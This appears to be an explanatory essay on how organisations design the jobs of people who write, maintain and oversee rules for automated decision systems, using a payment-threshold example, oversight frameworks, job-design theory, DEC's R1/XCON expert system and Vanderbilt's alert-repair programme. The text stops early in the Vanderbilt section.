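# Who writes, maintains and supervises the rules on automated decision systems: job design for overseers of AI in organisations

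## The jobs involved, and what job-design theory says about them

An automated decision system is software that decides cases without waiting for a person to decide each one. Banks use these systems to release or block payments, hospitals to warn doctors about risky prescriptions, and car companies to steer test vehicles through traffic. People set rules that limit how the software acts. A rule may be a threshold, a permission, a condition that sends a case to a person, or an instruction in ordinary language. Someone has to write the rules, update them, monitor their results and answer for them when they fail. Organisations have divided this work in very different ways since at least 1980.

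Organisational psychologists study how such work is assigned to people, a subject they call work design or job design. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work in defining it as the content and organisation of a person's tasks, activities, relationships and responsibilities. Much of the theory grew out of studies of factory and office workers in the 1970s. It applies to overseers of AI because they too have hours, a manager and a workload.

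### One payment rule and five jobs

A company might use software to pay its suppliers. The software pays every invoice on its due date, but holds any payment above 5,000 euros until a person has reviewed it. The stakes are mostly financial, but Salgado-Criado, in *Human oversight of artificial intelligence*, treats oversight as a branch of operations management that an organisation needs at any level of risk, because it serves technical and business goals as well as safety. Even this simple payment rule involves five different jobs.

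The first job is writing the rule. Whoever set the threshold at 5,000 rather than 2,000 also decided how many suppliers wait for their money and how large a forged invoice can be before anyone looks at it. As prices rise, more ordinary invoices exceed the threshold, so the company needs a rule owner, a person or group with both the authority and the duty to keep the rule correct after it is written. The owner changes the number through a rule interface, such as a settings screen or a file. Without such an interface, the owner has to wait for programmers to rebuild the software to change the threshold.

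In many companies, a finance director or risk committee must approve a new threshold before it takes effect. This person or body, the approver, typically sees proposals and summaries but seldom the payments themselves.

An overseer monitors the system's behaviour and results, and intervenes when necessary. The overseer of the payment rule might count how many held payments turned out to be fraudulent and how many honest suppliers were paid late. Some overseers can change the threshold when the figures look bad, while others can only report the problem.

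Reviewers handle single decisions. Each held payment reaches a reviewer as an alert, a message that something needs a person's attention or decision, and the reviewer releases or refuses the payment. The reviewer may also notice and stop a suspicious invoice for 3,000 euros that the software was about to pay. This is an override, which replaces one output without changing the rule. If the same forger sends another invoice for 3,000 euros the next morning, the software will pay it unless the reviewer happens to notice that one too.

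Finally, somebody has to answer for the outcome to auditors, the board or a court. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses "accountability" to mean an obligation to explain and justify one's conduct. Suppose a forger learns about the threshold and collects 4,900 euros a month for a year, without the reviewer ever receiving an alert. The owner set the threshold, the approver agreed to it, and the overseer could have spotted the cluster of invoices just below it. Yet a company in a hurry to name someone may well start with the reviewer, whose job title contains the words "payment review".

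In a small firm one person does all five jobs, so it is clear who knew what. A large bank may spread them over five departments. Either arrangement can work if the people who learn that a rule is failing can change it, or at least reach somebody who can.

### Gates and switches

Discussions of automation usually describe people as "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, find these phrases too loose, since writers apply "in the loop" both to someone who labels training examples for a learning system and to a manager who could in theory overturn its hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux propose a causal test instead. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person can prevent, modify or override it. They compare the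 person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

The payment reviewer is both a gate and a switch, depending on the invoice amount. For an invoice of 6,000 euros the reviewer is a gate, because no money moves without the reviewer's decision, but for one of 3,000 euros the reviewer is at most a switch. Whoever writes the threshold therefore also decides when human judgement is required and when it is only a possible correction.

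In an older scale of levels of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the two arrangements are adjacent. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 the human has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. Baum and Laux object that the scale presents the step between them as one more increment, when the person's role changes in kind. If nobody is at the desk, payments that need approval pile up and suppliers start to telephone, whereas payments subject to a veto go out and look exactly like payments that somebody has checked.

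Gates are not necessarily safer. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on every item without thinking is a necessary step in the process but oversees nothing. Baum and Laux say a human overseer must be systematically prepared for the task and able to monitor consciously and intervene in ways that substantially reduce risks. Someone who meets that standard and leaves a payment alone has done real work, even if the payment would have gone out without them, because they would have stopped a bad one.

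They also see a difficulty in giving both roles to one person, as companies often do because no one else is available. Taking part in the process makes the person familiar with it, but takes away some of the distance needed to criticise it. They suggest either an independent overseer at another level of the organisation, or a design that shows the person where independent benchmarks disagree with his or her own judgement. They expect either measure to reduce the conflict but not remove it.

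### Correcting now, later or in advance

Corrections also differ in when they happen, and Baum and Laux distinguish three modes. In synchronous oversight, a person watches operations as they happen and can intervene at once, as when a clerk stops an outgoing payment. In asynchronous oversight, the person reviews logs daily or weekly, too late to stop the payments in the log but in time to adjust the system for later ones. In anticipatory oversight, someone sets limits before the system acts, and nobody needs to be watching when it does.

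Oversight is synchronous if the person can still change the decision at hand, however much time has passed. If the software collects a week's payments and releases them on Friday after a review, the review is synchronous because it comes before any payment takes effect. Asynchronous and anticipatory oversight are both limited because nobody can change the decision at hand. For example, setting a better threshold next month does not recover the 4,900 euros that went out this morning.

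Sometimes an overseer can only act in advance. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency, faster than any driver could correct it. A person can only adjust the sensitivity or the trigger distance beforehand. They expect the same problem with AI agents, whose speed, opacity and scale may make it impossible to judge actions one at a time. The overseer then has to judge whether the range of decisions open to the system is narrow enough, rather than whether a given decision was acceptable.

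Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as oversight only if three requirements are met together. The limits must apply to a decision process in live use, they must be tailored to a particular setting rather than to the system's behaviour in general, and people must be able to inspect how the system behaves and revise the limits accordingly. Without such requirements, every programmer would be an overseer, because every design choice constrains what a system will later do. Baum and Laux give the most weight to revision, so a choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life is design, even if the organisation calls it oversight.

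An organisation can revise a rule only if the results reach the rule owner, the owner has a working rule interface and the authority to use it, and someone has time for the work. A finance manager who set the threshold at 5,000 euros exercised anticipatory oversight until leaving the company without a successor for that duty. The company still has the threshold, but no one uses it to oversee anything. The same happens when the software vendor keeps control of the threshold and ignores requests to change it, because the buyer can study its payment log every week but cannot act on what it learns.

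All this work is conceptual. Baum and Laux offer definitions and examples but do not measure whether people who set limits in advance prevent more harm than people who check cases. They leave a fuller account of anticipatory oversight to later work.

### Three layers of oversight

A company that takes revision seriously soon has several people watching the same system for different purposes. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides this oversight into at least three layers, with examples from medical imaging. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. Systemic oversight covers many cases and changes the system or the way people work with it, as when a designer notices that a model's performance is drifting and retrains it. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts.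 For example, a hospital's compliance officer might read patient reports and order that the model be retrained.

In the payment company, the reviewer works in the real-time layer, the rule owner works in the systemic layer, and an internal auditor covers compliance. One person can hold several of these roles. Gaube and colleagues describe a radiologist who uses the diagnostic software, overrides it on a particular scan, and then reports the pattern of errors to the people responsible for the model. The report matters as much as the override. For example, a payment reviewer who keeps seeing invoices for slightly more than 5,000 euros from new suppliers may suspect that similar invoices are arriving just under that threshold, but only the rule owner can act on that suspicion.

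Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template for documenting who does what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found two formally designated overseers, each of whom could have left the work to the other. This finding comes from filling in the template rather than observing a workplace, but it shows how formally naming more overseers can reduce oversight. They also warn that making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it creates an illusion of human control.

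### What an overseer needs

To say when a person has those means, Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions, which an effective overseer must meet together.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A working stop button gives causal power, but a broken one is a "pseudo-option", as is an objection form that nobody reads. The power needed depends on the setting. A factory robot may need a manual control, while for software that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that a person can disregard the ranking and report the fault to the supplier.

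Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions are available and what effects they would have. This knowledge need not be perfect. A payment reviewer lacks epistemic access if they can see the amount and the supplier's name but not that the supplier changed its bank details the day before.

The self-control condition concerns the overseer's ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or tedium can take that ability away. Sterz and colleagues count oversight of a fleet of self-driving vehicles as ineffective if the work is so uneventful that a normal person's mind will wander. The fault then lies in the job, and warning the next overseer more sternly would not fix it.

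Finally, the overseer needs fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risks. Malice is the extreme failure, but conflicts of interest are more common. For example, a personnel manager who must both invite the most promising candidates and correct unfairness in the software's ranking has two duties that can conflict.

Sterz and colleagues adopt an account on which causal power, epistemic access and self-control are also the conditions for moral responsibility. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible one with the right intentions. The same conditions can be used to judge whether an overseer is to blame. The reviewer who had no alert about the 4,900-euro invoices and no say over the threshold lacked both knowledge and power, and so was not morally responsible for the loss, regardless of the job description. Sterz and colleagues add that legal responsibility can differ.

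These frameworks agree fairly well, but their agreement is limited evidence that they are right, because the papers share authors. Kevin Baum co-wrote all three papers that the last few pages are based on, and Markus Langer and Johann Laux each co-wrote two of them.

### Why people stop looking

Even an overseer who has all the right controls is vulnerable to automation bias, the well-known tendency to accept an automated system's output even when other evidence shows that it is wrong. A definition that Sterz and colleagues quote describes people using the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". For example, a reviewer who sees a green "low risk" label may overlook changed bank details on the same screen.

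When a system is nearly always right, it makes sense for people to focus their attention elsewhere, so automation bias is not simply laziness. Sterz and colleagues note that the bias is most likely with reliable systems. A long run without bad consequences can produce what Parasuraman and Manzey called "learned carelessness". One possible remedy is to have reviewers form their own view of a case before they see the software's. Making people think first seems to help in part, though they like the system less.

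Attention can also decline during long monitoring, even when the software makes no recommendation. People are poor at watching for rare events over long periods. Gaube and colleagues list prolonged passive monitoring among the persistent obstacles to human control, and add that employers can make matters worse with productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. Baum and Laux draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 essay on the "ironies of automation" to make the related point that a person who moves from doing the work to supervising it has less practice and is less engaged, but still has to cope when something goes wrong.

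Sterz and colleagues list job design among the things that help or hinder an overseer, and some of their examples show how an organisation's own design choices can lead to bad decisions. An overseer with a badly designed job may override correct outputs just to feel needed. One who must file a report after every override may let a wrong output stand because the report is a nuisance or hard to justify.

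### The job characteristics model

The best-known theory of what makes a job motivating is the job characteristics model. *Motivation through the Design of Work* (Hackman and Oldham, 1976) tested it on 658 employees in 62 jobs at seven organisations. The model has five characteristics. Skill variety is the range of activities and abilities the work requires. Task identity is how far a person completes a whole, identifiable piece of work. Task significance is how much the work affects other people's lives or work. Autonomy is freedom to schedule the work and choose how to do it. Feedback is clear, direct information from the work itself about how well one is doing.

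Variety, identity and significance should make the work feel meaningful. Autonomy should make people feel responsible for the results, and feedback lets them know what the results are. Hackman and Oldham thought that motivation from within depends on having all three of these experiences, and therefore combined the characteristics by multiplication:

Motivating potential = (skill variety + task identity + task significance) / 3 × autonomy × feedback

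Each characteristic is rated from 1 to 7, so the result can range from 1 to 343. High significance can make up for low variety because the two are added together, but nothing makes up for a lack of autonomy or feedback. A job rated 7 for variety, identity and significance but 1 for autonomy and feedback scores 7 in total.

Two hypothetical versions of the payment reviewer's job illustrate this. In one, the reviewer releases or refuses held payments and hears nothing more about them. In the other, the reviewer can also revise the rules and see the results.

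| Characteristic | Decides single payments only | Also revises the rules and sees the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Skill variety | 2 | 4 |
| Task identity | 2 | 5 |
| Task significance | 6 | 6 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 5 |
| Feedback | 2 | 5 |
| Motivating potential | (2+2+6)/3 × 2 × 2 = 13.3 | (4+5+6)/3 × 5 × 5 = 125 |

Significance is equally high in both columns, because fraud does the same damage no matter who is allowed to edit the threshold. The low scores on the left follow the descriptions in *Applying Job Design Criteria for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Hamouche, Dettling and Wäfler, 2025), which adapts the model to jobs that involve AI and describes high, medium and low levels of each characteristic. When task identity is low, people perform isolated actions without seeing how these fit into a complete task. When autonomy is low, they follow fixed steps and choose among predefined options.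 Hamouche and colleagues argue that many AI systems only let people accept or reject an output, and that this makes them passive and slows their learning. They have not yet tested their scale in real workplaces.

Telling reviewers how their cases turned out, without giving them control over the rules, would help somewhat. Raising feedback alone from 2 to 5 increases the first job's score from 13.3 to 33.3. Raising autonomy to 5 as well brings it to 83.3, and making the work more varied and whole accounts for the rest of the increase to 125.

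These figures are less exact than they look. Hackman and Oldham compared their multiplicative formula with a plain sum of the five scores, and the sum did slightly better. The sum correlated at 0.51 with internal motivation, 0.52 with general satisfaction and 0.67 with satisfaction about personal growth, while the formula correlated at 0.46, 0.49 and 0.63. They judged the differences too small to matter in practice. Later research mostly favoured the sum. Boonzaier, Ficker and Rust (2001), in *A review of research on the Job Characteristics Model*, cite an analysis of nearly 200 studies in which the sum predicted work outcomes better, and a study of 1,193 Canadian blue-collar workers that also favoured the sum. However, a study of 94 nursing employees found the original formula better at detecting whether other factors alter the effect of job characteristics. The review recommends using the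 sum.

If the ratings are added instead of multiplied, the two reviewers' jobs score 14 and 25 out of a possible 35. The second job still scores higher, but by a factor of less than two rather than more than nine. The model is a reasonable checklist for finding what a job lacks, but a company can't use it to work out how many times better a new arrangement would be.

A more serious weakness is that the five characteristics are only weakly linked to performance. Boonzaier and colleagues report solid links with how people feel about their work, but the values for how well they do it were between 0 and 0.13 in the large analysis. In the 1976 data, the motivating potential score correlated at 0.48 with internal motivation but only at 0.24 with supervisors' ratings of effectiveness. So the theory gives good reason to think that a reviewer with power over the rules will be more satisfied, but much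 less reason to think they will catch more forgeries. The case for better oversight has to rest on the causal power and knowledge that come with the wider job, and on whether the reviewer uses them.

People also differ in what they want from work. Hackman and Oldham found that richer jobs appealed most to employees with a strong desire for personal growth. But even among the quarter of employees with the weakest desire, those in richer jobs tended to be more satisfied. Hackman and Oldham saw no sign that such jobs did any group more harm than good.

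### Demands, control and the length of the queue

None of the five characteristics measures how much work there is. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Design Work to Prevent Burnout* criticises the 1976 model for leaving out the demands, such as workload, that drive burnout. This omission is serious for an overseer's job, because a company could give the duty of revising the rules to a reviewer who already has a full queue, and the job would still score 125.

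Karasek (1979), in *Job Demands, Job Decision Latitude, and Mental Strain*, put workload at the centre of his demand-control model. The model classifies jobs by their psychological demands and by the worker's decision latitude, meaning the authority to make decisions and the chance to use skill. Jobs with high demands are high-strain if latitude is low and active if it is high, and people learn in active jobs. Jobs with low demands are passive if latitude is low and low-strain if it is high. In his account, strain arises when demands exceed latitude, because people who cannot act on the pressure they face are left with tension they would otherwise turn into work.

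Karasek tested the idea on national surveys of working men in the United States and Sweden, leaving women out because housework complicated the relation between job and mental state. In both countries, the combination of heavy demands and low latitude was associated with mental strain. Demands and latitude were almost unrelated in the American data, with a correlation of 0.11, so many of the men faced heavy demands without matching latitude. Karasek concluded that employers could reduce strain by giving workers more latitude, without cutting the demands on which output may depend.

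The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Demand/Control Model* (2011) places assemblers, freight handlers and inspectors in the high-strain group, and lawyers, engineers and managers in the active group. Of these jobs, the inspector's is the most like the alert reviewer's, since both involve judging items at a pace set by a machine. If reviewers have no say over the rules, their job is high-strain when there are many alerts and passive when there are few. The ILO Encyclopaedia associates passive jobs with a gradual loss of skills. Later researchers added social support to the model because the risk of illness was highest among people with high demands, little control and little help from colleagues.

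The SMART model draws these strands together. *The SMART model of work design* describes good work by five characteristics:

- stimulating: variety of tasks and skills, and problems to solve
- mastery: feedback, and clarity about one's role
- autonomous: control over timing, methods and decisions
- relational: social support, significance for others, and contact with the people who benefit
- tolerable: low levels of overload, of conflict between roles, and of conflict between work and home

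Faas and colleagues have since applied it to the screens that overseers use. For a payment reviewer's job, its main improvement on the 1976 model is the last item, because a manager can use simple arithmetic to work out, before anyone starts, whether the job will be tolerable.

Suppose the payment rule and a few others like it produce 600 alerts a day, and reviewing each one properly takes three minutes. That is 30 hours of work. A full-time reviewer may have six usable hours a day after breaks, meetings and handovers, so the company needs five reviewers, and they have no slack. If one of them is ill, 120 alerts remain at the end of the day. If the volume rises by a tenth, the full team falls 60 alerts behind each day, and after ten working days the backlog equals a full day's work for the whole team. The reviewers can also keep up by looking less closely. Four people can clear 600 alerts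 if they spend 2.4 minutes on each instead of three, and the log will record 600 completed reviews, just as it would for five people working at the proper pace.

A team with authority over the rules could instead reduce the number of alerts. If exempting suppliers with a long clean record cut alerts by a third, to 400 a day, reviewing them would take 20 hours a day instead of 30. Whether the exemption is safe depends on what the missing alerts would have caught, so somebody has to study old cases before the change and new ones after it. Five people with 600 alerts a day have no time for that study, so a company that wants its reviewers to repair the rules must first hire a sixth person or accept a temporary backlog.

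## Digital Equipment Corporation, 1980: a team hired to maintain an expert system's rules

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer manufacturer, let customers choose the parts of their machines. In the late 1970s, buyers of the VAX-11/780, a computer that filled several cabinets, could pick from about 400 components, and most of the systems DEC sold were one of a kind. For each order, somebody had to check whether the parts would work together, identify what the customer had forgotten, and decide where everything went in the cabinets. After several failed attempts to write a program for this task, DEC began regular use of R1, later called XCON, in January 1980. R1 was an expert system, a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists.

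John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote most of the early rules. *The Formative Years*, his 1981 history of the project, gives as much space to the people around the software as to the software. McDermott was writing about his own work, but he was frank about what went wrong.

### How R1 worked

R1 took a customer's order, added or replaced parts until the order was complete and consistent, and drew diagrams showing how the 90 or so components of a typical system fitted together. Technicians used those diagrams to assemble the machine.

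The rules had an if-then form. McDermott (1980), in *R1*, translates several of them into English, including a small family that deals with power supplies. Slightly simplified, one of them is:

- **If** R1 is assigning power supplies, a module sits at a known position in a cabinet, the cabinet has room for that module's power supply, the order has no power supply left, and the voltage and frequency are known,
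- **then** put another power supply on the order, choosing one that matches the other components electrically.

In the ordinary case, the order includes a spare power supply, and a companion rule puts it in the cabinet. A special rule applies only if the module is a "unibus adaptor", which also needs a particular regulator. When both rules fit, R1 uses the special one because it matches more details of the situation. A programmer could therefore add an exception without changing the general rule.

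This made repairs fairly easy at first. When R1 produced a bad configuration, McDermott found the rule responsible and asked an expert what he would have done instead, and how he would have known to do it. Sometimes McDermott only had to copy the rule and add a condition. More often R1 lacked some information, and he had to write extra rules to gather it.

He depended on these conversations because the experts could not list the exceptions in advance. They would assure him that they had given him all the relevant knowledge, then see R1's output, look at him strangely and ask how it could have done that. The prototype of April 1979 had about 250 rules and could configure simple orders. By September R1 had about 750, so the special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task.

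### The editor becomes a supervisor

Before R1, employees called technical editors configured each system by hand in DEC's assembly plants. *R1 And Beyond*, an account by DEC employee Polit, describes how they examined orders, identified parts that would not work together and wrote instructions for assembly. This work had become a bottleneck.

When R1 arrived, the technical editor for VAX-11/780 systems became its "supervisor". The supervisor examined R1's diagrams and gave the correct ones to the technicians. If a diagram was wrong because the database described a component incorrectly, the supervisor told Vaidis Mongirdas, the engineer who corrected the database. If a rule was wrong, McDermott fixed it on his next monthly visit. Until then, R1 could repeat the mistake on every similar order.

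The supervisor was what Baum and Laux call a gate, because the technicians were supposed to build only from diagrams that had passed the check. The supervisor could stop a bad diagram and report what had caused the problem, but could not remove the cause.

DEC also wanted a group of its own to take over from Carnegie Mellon. It spent several months deciding what the group should do, where it belonged in the company and who should run it. By May 1980 it had a plan for twelve people. Arnold Kraft managed the group, and the other eleven had three kinds of work:

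- Three people collected data, which meant keeping the descriptions of components complete and correct.
- Five people maintained and developed the program. They corrected its rules and extended it to other computers.
- Three people worked on "process development", meaning the flow of information between R1 and the factories, engineers and sales staff who used it.

Seven of the twelve had started by August, and the rest by December. The group as a whole was now the rule owner. McDermott doesn't mention anyone outside the group who had to approve rule changes.

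R1's rules were written and edited in the programming language OPS5, which largely determined who could repair them. The data and process staff needed no special training. The five rule maintainers needed about three months on average to become proficient in OPS5, and some of them had hardly programmed before. They also had to learn the system itself, and Polit reports that the group took about a year, with much help from Carnegie Mellon, to take over maintenance. By then R1 had about 1,000 rules, most of them written by other people.

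### The problem report

One of the process staff's first acts was to design a form. When plant supervisors believed R1 had configured a system wrongly, they filled in the form and sent it to the group. Mongirdas read it, decided whether the configuration really was wrong, and looked for the cause. The group then assigned the problem according to what he had found.

| What Mongirdas found | Who dealt with it |
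|---|---|
| A wrong description of a component | Data collectors |
| A wrong rule | Rule maintainers, working with the data collectors |
| A missing rule | Rule maintainers, working with the data collectors |
| An error in the order as someone had entered it | Process staff |
| No fault, because the person reporting it was confused | Process staff |

Under this arrangement, supervisors didn't have to diagnose the software. They only had to recognise a bad configuration, which their old job had taught them to do, and someone who knew the components worked out what had gone wrong. Someone was also responsible for every kind of problem, including the confused reports, which went to the people who explained R1 to its users. The weak point was that every form passed through one man, Mongirdas. He had been correcting the component data himself, so he must sometimes have been judging his own work.

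From May to the end of December 1980, supervisors sent in forms for about 40% of the orders R1 processed. McDermott says the problems fell "fairly evenly" into the five classes. If each form described one problem, each class came to very roughly 8% of orders. Wrong data, wrong rules and missing rules would then account for about 24% of orders, and entry errors and confused reports for the other 16%. So R1 was probably getting about three orders in four right, or somewhat fewer if supervisors missed some mistakes. People at DEC had expected it to reach at least 90% soon after testing, and many were disturbed.

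None of the five classes covered a rule that worked as its author intended but did not suit the plant. In July 1980 a plant manager mentioned that R1 was less helpful than it might be because it always added missing parts to incomplete orders. McDermott was shocked, since adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building R1. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and for these the plant assembled what it could, then asked the customer whether to add the missing parts or ship the leftover ones as spares. R1's diagrams did not fit this practice because they included parts the customer had not yet approved.

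The programmers changed R1 to configure incomplete orders twice, once with the missing parts added and once without the components that depended on those parts. The change took one person less than a month, but the programmers learned it was needed only after half a year of regular use and a complaint from a manager.

### Why the test had not found the faults

DEC had tested R1 in October and November 1979, when six experts examined its output for the 50 most recently booked orders, in batches of ten. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes. McDermott and Mongirdas corrected the causes after each batch, and R1 then reran the orders it had got wrong. The experts were extremely impressed. Ten of the mistakes were at a finer level of detail than human configurers worked out, and the experts thought R1 would probably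 do better than people, because people's attention lapses. DEC concluded that R1 was ready for regular use.

If each of the 12 mistakes fell in a different order, 24% of the 50 test orders had a mistake. That is close to the rough share of orders affected by faulty rules or data in 1980. The match is partly luck, because the supervisors and the six experts did not check in the same way or at the same level of detail. Still, the test had already given a fair idea of how R1 would perform on orders it had not seen. The expectation of 90% seems to have come from the corrected results, which showed that R1 could configure the orders its programmers had just repaired it for. That is much weaker evidence of how it would handle new ones.

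Fifty orders were also too few to test all the rules. In a separate analysis of 20 orders, McDermott found that R1 used about a third of its rules on every order, another third on none, and the rest on only some. If one order in a hundred contains a certain awkward combination of parts, the chance that a sample of 50 includes no such order is 0.99 to the power of 50, or about 60%. A product with hundreds of components has many rare combinations, so a plant that processes orders all year will regularly receive orders that contain one.

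For most of 1980, DEC's plants used different rules from the ones it had tested. After the test, McDermott and three colleagues rewrote R1 in OPS5, which had replaced an older version of the language. A straight translation would have taken a few weeks, but they also reorganised the rules, which took about four months of one person's work and reduced them from 750 to about 500. They deleted about 100 rules that only checked whether a step had finished, and 50 that fetched component data. They cut another 150 by removing duplicates and replacing groups of narrow rules with general ones. They also wrote about 50 new rules to add functions or replace older code. The result was easier to read, but McDermott does not describe a second test like the one in 1979.

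The average order had become considerably more complex by June 1980, and in October two members of the group extended R1 to another computer, the VAX-11/750. By December R1 had about 850 rules. Of the 350 or so added since June, only about 100 supplied missing knowledge that the problem reports had revealed. About 50 handled the double run for incomplete orders, about 100 covered special requirements of customers who bought many similar machines, and another 100 dealt with floor plans for the customer's computer room. Most of the growth therefore came from new requests, and even a rule set that passed every test in June would have needed a good deal of work by December.

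McDermott had told DEC's managers for two years that R1 would need a long apprenticeship and would still make mistakes afterwards. He worried that they had accepted only the part about the apprenticeship. He thought they saw R1 as a program, which is finished when it has no more bugs. He compared it to a human expert, and wrote, "When experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead."

### Sixty rules a week

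The group took over development in January 1981. Polit, writing when R1 had 2,500 rules, says that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. When DEC acquired a related program to help sales staff choose components, the R1 maintainers were too busy to look after it, so DEC had to train other employees. It afterwards set up a formal training programme with a fourteen-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. The programme took about a year, roughly as long as the original group had needed to learn on the job.

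By 1987 XCON, as DEC now called it, had 6,200 rules. Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that about half of them changed every year, or about 60 a week. In the second half of 1980, the rule set had grown by about 13 rules a week. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was becoming harder to change.

| Date | Rules | What had happened |
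|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype |
| September 1979 | 750 | Experts had corrected its output |
| June 1980 | 500 | Rewrite in OPS5 |
| December 1980 | 850 | Problem reports and new functions |
| 1987 | 6,200 | About half the rules changing each year |

A later rule, reproduced with comments in the University of Auckland's undated course text *Configuring the Computer System*, illustrates the difficulty. It has 14 conditions and five actions, and determines whether one type of disk drive can go into one type of cabinet. Several conditions depend on what other rules have already done. For example, every drive on a different connection must already have its place, and the ordinary cabinets must have no disk space left. The rule then records that the drive needs a cable, and other rules select the cable and its length.

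If a maintainer changes how XCON fills the ordinary cabinets so that one disk space now stays empty, the rule for the special cabinet will stop working, although nobody has edited it. The maintainer can discover this only by knowing that the rule exists or by running one of the few orders that need it. In 1980 McDermott had found that such side effects were rare and mostly stayed within the group of rules for a single step, but R1 then had fewer than 800 rules. A set of 6,200 rules is about seven times as large as a set of 850, but it contains about 53 times as many possible pairs (about 19.2 million, compared with 361,000). The great majority of pairs never affect each other, because R1 checks only the rules for the step it is working on, but a maintainer still has to know which pairs do.

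The maintainers did not control the pace either. Wright, Weixelbaum and colleagues (1993) were building a similar system for telephone equipment at AT&T. Their paper, *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing*, calls the effort of keeping R1's rules up to date and consistent the most serious drawback of its design. They found nearly the same rate of change in some of their own products, and explain that timing is the worst part for maintainers, because the rules for a new product are needed on the day it launches, however long they take to write. In the demand-control model, such deadlines place heavy demands on maintainers, who may have great freedom in how they write a rule but no say in when it is due.

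To make maintenance easier, DEC began writing XCON's successor in a new rule language called RIME. Soloway and colleagues evaluated the new version's potential to ease maintenance while DEC was still writing it, which was too early to measure how maintainers coped with years of ordinary changes. According to Wright and colleagues, the project also divided the rules into modules so that each maintainer could specialise in part of the product range, since DEC's products had become too complex for one person. This makes each maintainer's task smaller, but somebody still has to watch for effects that cross from one module to another.

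No language could reduce the number of new products, and by September 1988 XCON had 10,129 rules, according to the University of Auckland text. The AT&T engineers, by contrast, chose a language that checked the product knowledge for contradictions, often before the system ran. Wright and colleagues say that product experts could understand the result with a little help and usually joined the programmers in inspecting it. They were describing their own system and had reason to favour it, but their choice addressed R1's original problem that the people who knew the product could not read the rules.

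DEC evidently thought the expense worthwhile. The University of Auckland text reports the company's own estimate that it saved about $40 million a year, while undated lecture notes from Middlesex University, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, put the savings at $25 million. Neither source explains how its figure was calculated.

### What configuring gave the editor that checking did not

McDermott does not report what the supervisors thought of their new job, but the job characteristics model can at least show which parts of the old job disappeared.

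A technical editor turned a customer's order into instructions for building a machine, which gave the job high task identity. It also took some skill, because an early decision about one cabinet could force the editor to go back and rearrange another. The supervisor received a finished diagram and either approved it or filled in a form. This required the same knowledge, but mainly to recognise mistakes. Task significance hardly changed, since a wrong diagram would still leave technicians with a machine they could not assemble.

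Autonomy probably fell furthest. Editors could draw a better arrangement if they thought of one, whereas supervisors could only report R1's mistakes on a form, even when it kept making the same one. Feedback depended on whether anyone replied. McDermott describes in detail how forms travelled from the plants to the maintainers, but mentions no regular reply to the supervisors. About a fifth of the reported problems were misunderstandings, and a supervisor who never heard why a form was mistaken had no reason to avoid sending another like it.

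The remaining work was difficult because R1's diagrams were more detailed than the ones editors had drawn, so supervisors had to judge choices they had never had to make themselves. Ten of the 12 mistakes in the 1979 test were at that level of detail, and the experts had needed about an hour per order to find them. According to the Middlesex University notes, R1 had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, or about 13,000 a year. Checking each for an hour would have occupied about ten people full time, at six usable hours a day. The notes also give R1's accuracy as 95 to 98%, so checkers would have found no mistakes in at least 19 of every 20 orders, which encourages automation bias.

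The loss affected the rules as well as the supervisor. R1 had improved because people who had learned by configuring computers themselves could say what was wrong with its output. Someone who became a supervisor in 1985 without ever having configured a computer would have had less to compare the diagrams with, and would have written less useful reports.

The five rule maintainers now did the satisfying part of the editors' old job, solving the configuration puzzles and seeing their solutions run in every American plant. DEC might have trained some of the editors for this work. They already knew the products, and recruits with almost no programming experience had learned OPS5 in three months. Letting editors change rules from their own plants would have been riskier, because all the plants shared one rule set and a change that fixed one plant's problem could have spoiled another plant's orders.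 The plants also needed people to keep checking the diagrams. But editors could have taken turns in the maintenance group, and the group could have returned every form with a note of what it had found and changed.

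## Vanderbilt's hospital alerts: asking clinicians to repair the rules

DEC separated the people who checked its expert system's output from the people who maintained its rules. In 2020 Vanderbilt University Medical Center (VUMC), a teaching hospital in Nashville, Tennessee, combined the two kinds of work for the alerts in its electronic health records. It invited the doctors, nurses and pharmacists who received the alerts to identify problems with them and propose repairs. The organisers named the programme Clickbusters and gave the best volunteers a "golden mouse" trophy.

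### What an alert rule contains

An electronic health record is the software in which clinicians read a patient's history and order drugs and tests. An alert rule in it has a trigger, one or more conditions, a recipient and a request. *Impact of an Alert-Based Inpatient Clinical Decision Support Tool* describes a rule that guards against a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat:

- trigger: someone orders a drug from a list that includes methadone and haloperidol
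- condition: an earlier heart tracing showed a QTc interval, a measure of how long the heart takes to reset between beats, of at least 500 milliseconds
- recipient: the person placing the order
- request: remove the order, or dismiss the warning and go ahead

This alert is interruptive, meaning the person must respond before doing anything else. Other alerts appear at the side of the screen, where a clinician can ignore them without clicking. Dismissing an alert of either kind is an override.

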